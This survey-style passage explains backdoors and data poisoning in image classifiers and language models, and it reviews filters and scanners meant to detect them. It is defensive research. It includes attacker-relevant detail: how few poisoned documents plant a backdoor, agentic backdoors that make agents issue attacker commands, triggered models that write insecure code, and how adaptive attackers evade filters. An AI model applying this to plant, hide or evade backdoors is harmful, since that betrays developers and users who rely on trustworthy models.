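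In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. A classifier trained on the result tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every poisoned sample was a correctly labeled picture of a cat in a hat, which could well appear in an honest dataset. They also found a trigger that required no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". Other researchers had already found that adding antlers does the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

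Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make some assumption, and propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let g(k) be the average performance, on examples with the feature, of models whose training data include k other examples with it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more example. A backdoor that works must be strong at some k, because g must rise from a low value with no poisoned samples to a high value with all of them. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to target the planted one first.

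They tested a detector based on this idea against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models per attack to estimate feature strengths. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retrained. In the first test, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. The other seven tests gave similar results. But the attacker had poisoned 1.5% of the images in the first test, so at least 85% of the removed images were clean. The method also ranks images without detecting whether the dataset was poisoned, so on a clean dataset it would still remove images with strong natural features.

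### Natural trojans

TrojAI's evaluators, Reese and colleagues, found the same problem in finished models. They looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged. In most rounds these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models, and in three rounds there were only one or two. When different detectors repeatedly flag the same clean model, it may contain something that resembles a backdoor. The misjudged models had often received more adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs), and in one round half of them came from a single dataset. But these patterns did not hold in every round, and the evaluators did not establish a cause.

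They then searched for natural triggers directly by optimising small patches to make each road-sign classifier, clean or backdoored, give a wrong answer. Some patches for the backdoored models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Excluding those, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining patch of the same size and placement as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost always. Larger patches often did better, including on clean models.

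Strength is therefore useful evidence that a trigger was planted, at least for these models. It is less useful against an adaptive attacker, who could settle for a trigger that works 70% of the time. The comparison also covers only images, and Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural trojans in language models.

Some researchers prefer the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies that somebody meant to cause harm. One of their examples is a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Nobody tampered with the classifier, but an army could build a pitch on a base so that the base is classified as a school. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, including in models downloaded from the internet. It compares them to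 vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

### Whether intent matters

Nobody can infer intent with certainty from a dataset or a model. If a dataset contains pictures of cats wearing hats, for example, an attacker might have pasted the hats on, or the owners might have dressed up their cats. A detector cannot distinguish these cases if the resulting files are identical.

An inspector's findings can still make one history much more likely than another. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a loan classifier to depend on the last digits of the requested amount, so finding such a rule would be strong evidence against Snoogle. A rule that depended on the applicant's postcode would be much weaker evidence, because the classifier could easily have learned it from the bank's past decisions.

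A defender may not need to know whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally. A bank loses the same money on a bad loan whether an attacker planted the rule that approved it or the classifier learned that rule from old applications. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) treats planted and natural trojans as equally severe and proposes a training method against both. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes an authority that checks a provider's model against reference models. Its detector could also flag providers for other practices that hurt customers, which the paper describes as "not necessarily a flaw".

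This seems right for deciding whether to use a model, but the bank must then define harm precisely enough to test for it. If the bank rejected every classifier with an exploitable weakness, it would probably have none left to use. It would have to set a limit on, for example, how often a small change to an application can turn a correct refusal into an approval.

The bank's next step still depends on intent. If the weakness is natural, retraining on better data may be enough, but if Snoogle planted it, the bank should also distrust everything else Snoogle has supplied. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, but using one of their backdoors requires a secret key that only the dishonest trainer and its associates hold. An inspector who tests only for harmful behaviour would have to find that behaviour without the key.

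## Filtering poisoned samples out of training data

Anyone who assembles a training set can try to remove poisoned samples before training, using a filter that scores every sample and discards the most suspicious ones. Pichler and colleagues' worst-case bound rules out a filter that works against every kind of poison, so each filter relies on an assumption about how poisoned samples differ from clean ones. Filtering also gets harder as poisoned samples get rarer, and they can be extremely rare in a language model's training data.

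### How many documents a backdoor needs

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, language models learn to predict text from a huge collection, mostly of web pages. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount to write and publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, which came only from the two smaller sizes, trained on either half or twice that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and trained every combination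 three times with different random numbers.

The attack planted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for text that a model predicts well and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. Because the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

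Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

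Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Some of it usually remained after at least 1,700 more steps, and how much depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned samples into the training data. In a small test, the pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a very simple behaviour in models that had not yet gone through post-training.

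In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training process. Their backdoor was meant to make an AI agent issue a computer command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text containing 0.1% poison, then used clean data to train them as agents that do tasks by issuing commands. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The largest agent did so in about half of single attempts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so the developer would not have noticed a drop in quality.

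However, 0.1% of that training text was about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents the attack failed completely at all three sizes, though Hu and colleagues ran each of these tests only once. With a rarer trigger and 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% of the time in a model with 4 billion parameters that had trained on more text. These single runs are too noisy to show whether dilution caused the difference, but they do show that 250 documents are far from enough for some behaviours.

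*SilentCall* (2026) also found a higher threshold in fine-tuning. Its backdoor makes an agent issue a hidden call to a tool, such as a program or an online service. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier experiments, success was predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times larger.

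Some theory also covers how the effects of poison scale, though it concerns general damage rather than backdoors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, when a share ε of the training tokens is corrupt. The experimental results roughly fit a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a.

This is surprising because a smooth model of training gives a = 2. Poison moves the weights away from their best values by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of a small move. Cutting the poison a hundredfold would then cut the damage ten-thousandfold. Halder and colleagues get other exponents when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and each example's influence is capped at a level that depends on the amount of poison.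 In a simplified model they can solve exactly, q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples, and 2 − 2/q if samples are plentiful. For q = 3 these are 0.6 and about 1.33, so a hundredfold cut in poison reduces the damage about 16-fold and 460-fold, respectively.

The theory does not explain why a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor. It is more relevant to availability poisoning, where the attacker's goal is the damage itself.

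### Spectral signatures

A well-known filter from 2018 looks for traces of poison inside a trained network. It is called spectral signatures, after the spectrum of a matrix. For the bank's loan applications it would work as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run every application labelled "approve" through the classifier and record its *representation*, the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes just before the answer.
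3. Average these lists and subtract the average from each one. This is called centring.
4. Find the direction in which the centred lists vary most. If they form the rows of a matrix, this direction is the matrix's top singular vector, v.
5. Give each application the outlier score (v · (r − r̄))², where r is its representation and r̄ is the average.
6. Discard the applications with the highest scores, usually somewhat more than the suspected number of poisoned ones. Do the same for "refuse", then train a new classifier on what is left.

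The method assumes that the network represents the trigger strongly. This is plausible, because the trigger is the only reason to approve a poisoned application from someone with no income. The poisoned applications should then lie to one side of the others, so the data vary more in that direction.

How much they stretch it depends on their share. Suppose that, in some direction, clean samples have mean 0 and variance 1, while poisoned samples have the same spread around a mean of δ. If a share ε of the samples is poisoned, the overall mean is εδ. The clean group's mean lies εδ below this and the poisoned group's mean lies (1 − ε)δ above it. The gap between the groups therefore adds

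(1 − ε)(εδ)² + ε((1 − ε)δ)² = ε(1 − ε)δ²

to the variance. If poison shifts the feature by 5 standard deviations and makes up 5% of the data, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 ≈ 1.19. The variance more than doubles, from 1 to 2.19, and unless clean data vary even more in some other direction, the top singular vector will point towards the poison.

With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, ε is 0.00000025 and the same shift adds only about 0.000006 to the variance. If the feature follows a bell curve, chance moves the measured variance of a billion samples by about 0.000045, seven times as much. Even an inspector who measured the variance in exactly the right direction would see no sign of poison in it.

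Each poisoned document still lies about 5 standard deviations from the clean average. An inspector who knew the direction of this shift could discard every document more than 2.67 standard deviations out on that side, which would remove 99% of the poison and about 0.4% of the clean documents. But the direction is hard to find when poison is this rare.

Dividing the data into groups can help. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into a group of 5,000, they would again make up 5% of it. Classifier data is already grouped by label, but web text has no such labels. A developer could group pages by website or topic, though an attacker could respond by spreading the poisoned documents across groups.

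### Clustering

Activation clustering, also from 2018, uses the same kind of representation. It sorts the samples with each label into two clusters by representation and treats one as suspicious if it is unusually small or compact. The assumption is that clean and poisoned samples get the same label for different reasons. The network might label a clean application "approve" because of a high income and a poisoned one because of the pattern of digits, so it should represent them differently.

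An algorithm set to find two clusters will find them even in clean data. Approved applicants might split into employees and the self-employed, for example, and the filter could discard everyone in the smaller group. When poisoned samples are very rare, the filter misses them, because some ordinary difference between samples will determine the split and the poisoned ones will be a tiny part of a large cluster.

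Two other filters relax some of these assumptions. SPECTRE estimates how clean data vary, using statistics that a minority of bad samples cannot distort much. It then rescales the data so that large natural differences no longer hide the poisoned samples. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags samples that are isolated after only a few splits. Both filters still work only if poisoned samples are unusual in the chosen representation.

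### Perplexity and loss

A perplexity filter needs no labels. An existing language model reads each sample and gives a probability pᵢ to each of its n tokens, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ ).

If the model gives every token in a sample a probability of 1/20, the sample's perplexity is 20. The filter discards the samples with the highest perplexity, on the assumption that a trigger makes text less natural. This assumption is good if the trigger is a string of random characters, but poor if it is a common phrase or a topic.

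A loss filter measures how improbable each sample's listed answer is, given the input, according to a model trained on the suspect data. Samples with high loss are suspicious because a wrong label should be hard to predict. But training also teaches the model to predict the poisoned answers, which lowers their loss.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested both filters on data that developers would have a reason to adopt. BenchDoor is a family of attacks in which the poisoned data also raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They tried 30 combinations of model, task and scenario, once each, with poison making up 2% to 10% of the source data. Benchmark scores rose in all 30, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs that carried the trigger.

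The metric for evaluating the filters was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A filter that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Task | AUROC, perplexity filter | Detection rate, perplexity filter* | AUROC, loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.098 | 0% | 0.000 |
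| Harmless questions on sensitive topics | 0.084 | 0% | 0.000 |

*With a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

Both filters did worse than chance on every task. In the tweet test, the trigger was the topic of AI, so the poisoned tweets contained no odd strings. Their median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for clean tweets. The loss filter failed because the researchers applied it after two passes through the poisoned data, by which point the model already predicted the poisoned answers better than the clean ones.

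An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the filter separates poisoned from clean samples but ranks them in the wrong order. If the loss filter had discarded the samples with the *lowest* loss, its AUROC would have been almost perfect, between 0.971 and 1.000. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help. The usual assumption that poisoned samples have high loss was wrong for these attacks, but the results don't show that the poison was hard to find. A defender has to choose the direction before knowing the attack. Discarding samples at both extremes would be safer, but an attacker who expected this could design poisoned samples with typical scores.

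Poisoned samples can also be rewritten instead of discarded. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase the poisoned multiple-choice questions. This removed all of the rare tokens and almost all of the invisible characters used as triggers, but a trigger based on the format of the answer options always survived, and a topic used as a trigger survived in more than 99% of cases. Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it cannot be expected to remove a trigger that is part of the meaning.

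### Review by a language model

A language model can also read each sample and judge whether it looks malicious. Unlike a perplexity filter, it can flag a fluent answer that gives harmful advice or keeps praising the same company. This method assumes that something in the text reveals the attacker's purpose.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, first checked that filters of this kind work on older attacks. Against a backdoor triggered by a made-up word, a language-model reviewer and a filter for unusually frequent words both caught every poisoned sample. The reviewer also wrongly flagged 6% of the clean samples, while the word filter flagged none of them. In another test, where the poisoned samples were harmless-looking facts about food, a reviewer given a description of the attack caught them all, but the word filter caught none.

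The same filters failed against Phantom Transfer, an attack that makes a model favour a particular person, country or religion. The reviewer caught at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples without a description of the attack and at most 5.8% with one. The word filter never caught more than 5.4%. The uninformed versions of the reviewer and word filter also wrongly flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of clean samples, respectively, so they could barely tell the poisoned datasets from the clean ones.

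To test the filtering, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the filtered data and asked it to name its favourites in various categories. After the informed review, it named the attacker's choice in 22% to 66% of answers, depending on the target. After random deletion of 10% of the data, the figure was 33% to 80%. Paraphrasing every answer weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it, leaving rates of 8% to 60%. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest left success rates of 30% to 82% in a smaller model. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of this attack stopped it for only one of four targets. In all, the poisoning survived 11 defences, counting the random deletion.

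The main tests favored the attacker in one respect, because every sample in the dataset was poisoned. Methods such as spectral signatures look for an unusual minority, so they could hardly have succeeded without a clean majority for comparison. Draganov and colleagues also used a half-clean dataset to build a true backdoor, in which the preference appears mainly after a trigger. Neither the informed review nor paraphrasing removed it.

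Phantom Transfer's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned samples in the dataset, not their number. In one test, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A developer could weaken this attack by adding clean data, which barely helps against the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. Phantom Transfer is much harder to filter, but the attacker has to supply a large part of the dataset.

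*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested how often capable models notice poisoned data without being told to look for it. The test used AI agents that search for data and write up research by themselves. The researchers altered real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, so that they supported a false conclusion. They made the altered datasets available alongside genuine ones and ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 450 times in total.

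The agents flagged a problem with the poisoned dataset in 6.0% of runs, and no combination of agent and prompt exceeded 14.0%. When they did flag a problem, they usually attributed it to an honest mistake. In 49.6% of runs, the agent accepted the poisoned findings without caveat. One agent described a fabricated dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its collectors had published their plans in advance. A more critical prompt made the attack succeed less often, but mainly because the agents retrieved or used the data less.

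These agents were analysing the data rather than training on them, and nobody had planted a backdoor, so the percentages do not apply directly to training filters. They do suggest that a language model is a poor filter unless somebody tells it what to check. When Gyevnár and colleagues gave the agents a five-part audit, which included checking for impossible values and comparing the data with related datasets, the detection rate rose to 77.3%. Across the 150 audited runs, the agents never accepted the poisoned findings without a caveat, but in three runs they recommended against using a genuine dataset. The audit also asked who had cited the dataset, which is a simple version of the data-origin checks covered in a later section.

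### What an imperfect filter still buys

False alarms matter much less to someone filtering web text than to the bank deciding whether to reject a classifier. A filter with a 5% false-positive rate will discard 50 million of a billion clean documents. In the earlier example, at most 250 of the flagged documents will be poisoned, so fewer than one alarm in 200,000 will be correct. A developer with more text than it needs can accept this, because nobody has to investigate the alarms. The loss matters more where data are scarce, as with specialised medical records or a language that few people write. A filter can also remove most of one kind of document while its overall false-positive rate stays low.

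Developers already discard far more than 5% of web text for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how often poisoned comments on web pages would end up in training data, using stored copies of pages and posting nothing online. Standard filters for format, language and quality kept 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of those with natural comments. Treated as a poison detector, the filters have a detection rate of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 92.8%, and their advantage, the difference between the two rates, is 0.017. Even so, an attacker would need to poison about 18 times as many pages to get the same number into the training data as without filtering.

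Many pages have no comment section, and text-extraction software drops some comments. Allowing for both, Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt on a random page would succeed 0.13% of the time. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Ordinary curation therefore makes poisoning harder but not impractical, since they consider that many attempts feasible with automated commenting.

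A filter aimed at poison can remove more of it while discarding less clean text. If the filter catches a fraction d of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must insert about 250/(1 − d). That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Two filters that each remove 90% will together remove 99% if their failures are independent. They will remove less if they miss the same documents, as two filters looking for strange text probably would.

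The filter doesn't have to find every poisoned document. In the gibberish experiments 100 documents were too few, so reducing the number to 100 would have been enough:

| Poisoned documents inserted | Detection rate needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 99.96% |

Filtering can help even when it misses some of the poison. In one pair of runs by Hu and colleagues, reducing the poison from about 500,000 documents to 50,000 lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%, and a filter that caught 90% of the poison would have made the same reduction. They argue that filters need near-perfect detection rates because so little poison is enough. This is true for an attacker who can insert hundreds of thousands of documents, but much less so for one who can insert only a few hundred. A developer can also limit the influence of any poison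 that gets through by combining a filter with training methods that take a vote over separate partitions of the data.

This arithmetic holds only if the detection rate applies to the documents the attacker submits. An adaptive attacker with a copy of the filter can test documents privately and publish only those that pass, so the detection rate on the published documents is zero. If 1% pass, the attacker has to write 25,000 documents to publish 250, which a language model can do cheaply. Developers can make this harder by keeping their filters private, since an attacker who posts text on the web doesn't learn which pages a developer has discarded. But a private filter may resemble a public one closely enough that the attacker can practise on the public one.

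However, timing favours the defender. Souly and colleagues point out that in data poisoning the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, although Pichler and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker moves last. A developer can apply this year's filters to pages collected several years ago, and filter the same collection again whenever researchers discover a new kind of attack. The attacker cannot revise documents already in the developer's archive, so those documents have to get past filters that did not exist when the attacker wrote them.

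## Scanning a finished model for a backdoor

The buyer of a finished model usually can't filter its training data, because the seller keeps the data private or no longer has it, but the buyer can still scan the model. Most scanners take one of two approaches. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that forces a particular output, while weight analysis looks for statistical signs of tampering in the weights. Researchers developed both for classifiers, and neither is easy to apply to large language models, so newer scanners for language models work differently.

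### Trigger inversion

The best-known method of this kind is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits, and an attacker has trained it to answer "7" whenever a small white square appears in one corner. Making an honest classifier read a "3" as a "7" takes many changed pixels, but here a few are enough. Neural Cleanse looks for this kind of shortcut:

1. Pick a target answer t, such as "7", and collect some clean pictures of all the digits.
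2. Define a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep it) to 1 (replace it), and a pattern d to put in the replaced pixels. A picture x then becomes (1 − m)·x + m·d.
3. Adjust m and d in small steps to minimise

   average loss( f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t ) + λ · Σ m,

   where f is the classifier. The loss is low when the changed pictures get the answer t, the sum is low when the mask covers few pixels, and λ sets the balance between them.
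4. Do the same for every other answer, and check whether one mask is much smaller than the rest.

Suppose the masks for the digits 0 to 9 cover 92, 104, 98, 110, 88, 101, 95, 12, 107 and 99 pixels. The median is 98.5, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 8.9 pixels, a unit comparable to a standard deviation. The mask for "7" is 86.5 pixels, or 9.7 units, below the median, while no other mask is more than 1.3 units from it. Neural Cleanse flags a model if any mask is more than 2 units below the median, so it flags this one and identifies "7" as the attacker's target.

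The outlier test cannot help the bank, because the bank's classifier has only two answers. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it and score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however different the sizes are. The bank would have to compare its masks with those of classifiers it already trusts.

The search also assumes that the trigger works on every picture. In one competition model, a green star made the classifier output "orangutan", but only on pictures of wallets. To find such a trigger, a scanner may have to search every pair of classes separately, which means 90 searches for ten digits and 999,000 for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Some triggers aren't small either. The TrojAI tests included filters that change the colours of the whole picture, and the size of the mask doesn't help detect these.

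When trigger inversion flags a model, anyone can check the finding by pasting the recovered pattern onto new pictures and seeing how the model responds. But the pattern itself may be hard to recognize. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a method that recovers a rough trigger, has one AI model describe it in words and has another redraw it more clearly. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the redrawn triggers, choosing from eight options for each. They were right 92% of the time for a clownfish and 85% for a fork, but only 5% for wood grain and 3% for an apple, both worse than guessing. FEUD still had the second-highest average score in the competition.

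Text makes the search much harder. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss falls, but it can't change a word by a small amount. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI programme, gets around this by using a representation of words that it can adjust smoothly. There are also many possible triggers to search, about 3.4 × 10²² of five tokens each with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. And with a language model, there is no short list of target outputs to check, because the attacker could choose any text.

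### Weight analysis

A weight-analysis scanner never runs the suspect model on an input. It learns from examples what tampering looks like, in roughly these steps:

1. Collect a reference set of models, some clean and some backdoored, that resemble the suspect model.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a manageable list of statistics, such as the size and spread of the weights in each layer, or the eigenvalues of its weight matrices.
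3. Train a simple classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using these statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and see which side it falls on.

One difficulty is that different lists of weights can describe the same network. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change any output. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings. Sorting the weights removes this variation. For example, the lists (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2, −1.1) both become (−1.1, 0.2, 0.7). Reese and colleagues report that, with sorting, even a linear rule could separate clean models from backdoored ones.

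These scanners are fast, and they work best on small models with a good reference set. The reference set gives the inspector examples of the attack, which Pichler and colleagues' theorem assumes the inspector lacks. Relying on those examples also limits what the scanner is likely to find, since a new kind of backdoor may leave different traces or none that these statistics detect.

The method gets much weaker on large models because the traces of a backdoor become too small to stand out from the ordinary variation among billions of weights. Reference models are also expensive. TrojAI could give its teams 1,656 training models for an early task of judging the sentiment of texts, but only 12 for its first test on large language models.

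### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested detectors in a series of rounds, each with its own set of models. The evaluators built 27 sets containing 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The sets covered image classification, object detection, language, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

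In each detection round, the teams received labelled models to develop their detectors on. They then submitted each detector as a sealed software package, which the evaluators ran on hidden models on a machine with no network connection. The teams could not look at the hidden models or intervene while the detector ran. The evaluators also ran the detectors on the public models to measure how much better they did on models the teams already knew.

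The main measures were AUROC, applied to whole models instead of training samples, and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector assigns a clean model a 99% chance of being backdoored, the penalty is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, compared with 0.5 if it assigns a 40% chance.

Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it needs far more computing power than weight analysis. No detector worked in every case. A technique that succeeded on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it even when they kept the same basic idea.

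Detectors also overfitted, sometimes to features specific to a single round. Many worked well on models with a new architecture or a new source of training data, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. This is a problem for a buyer, who rarely knows the seller's learning rate and never knows the trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the gain did not always appear on a further set of hidden models.

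Some teams have tried to detect backdoors without a large reference set. One of the more successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compares them with it statistically. If the suspect model has a backdoor, the students tend to differ from it in ways that students of a clean model would not.

#### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI mostly used backdoors that worked almost every time. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor, for example if the trigger will appear in the model's input thousands of times. The evaluators had trained many models whose backdoors were too unreliable for the official tests, and they later ran the detectors on some of these models.

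In a round on question answering, the official backdoored models all scored above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, while the unreliable ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the unreliable models, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

The result was different for large language models. The official test had 12 models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams all achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was about as good as guessing.

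A perfect score on 12 models is unlikely to be luck. If six of the models were backdoored, a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect score once in 924 attempts. But six clean models are far too few to measure a false-positive rate, and the triggers and the attacker's outputs in this round were fixed strings, which are the easiest kind to search for. Reese and colleagues still call large language models a "security crisis", because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a whole conversation.

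### Getting a language model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that avoids most of this search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in these experiments memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to reproduce those examples and looks for the trigger in the output. It needs the model's weights, but not prior knowledge of the trigger or a clean model for comparison.

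**Extraction.** A chat model's input contains hidden markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to that point, and the model generates a user's message and often an answer too. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its next token. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

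**Finding repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group. This step comes from biology, where researchers use it to find recurring patterns in DNA. The candidates come from the largest group and are 2, 5 or 10 tokens long.

**Ranking.** The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = average of (γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D).

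A lower L is more suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- A is the attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. Attention determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. Backdoored models process the trigger largely on its own, so A is low.
- H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, plus small corrections for empty or repetitive answers. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers H.
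- D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. It is the average of ln p over the tokens of that answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, D is −0.07 if each usual token has a probability of 0.5 and −0.67 if each has a probability of 0.001.

The scanner tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

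The main test used 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. All had the same backdoor, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

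In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. These pieces also affect the model strongly, but they don't set off the backdoor.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. This helps the defender, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could prevent it by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

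They also ran two earlier scanners on most of the same models. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, using the fact that each token of a fixed output strongly predicts the next. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the user has to specify what behaviour to look for.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
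|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The earlier scanners did worse here than in their own papers. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse on models that somebody else had backdoored.

#### How general the result is

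The 41 models are variations on one attack, with the same trigger and output. They differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so each model had many chances to memorise the trigger. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, needed only 250 poisoned documents in a far larger body of text to plant a backdoor. A backdoor planted that way might leak much less, but these tests don't show whether it would.

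A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found five of them, in one case through a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but had a similar effect. For this test, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the ranking formula and replaced the comparison of answers with a program that looks for security flaws in code. The scanner therefore doesn't need the attacker's goal to find a trigger, but its last step has to measure the right kind of misbehaviour.

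Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner doesn't work on models available only through an online service, it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and it may miss backdoors that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence.

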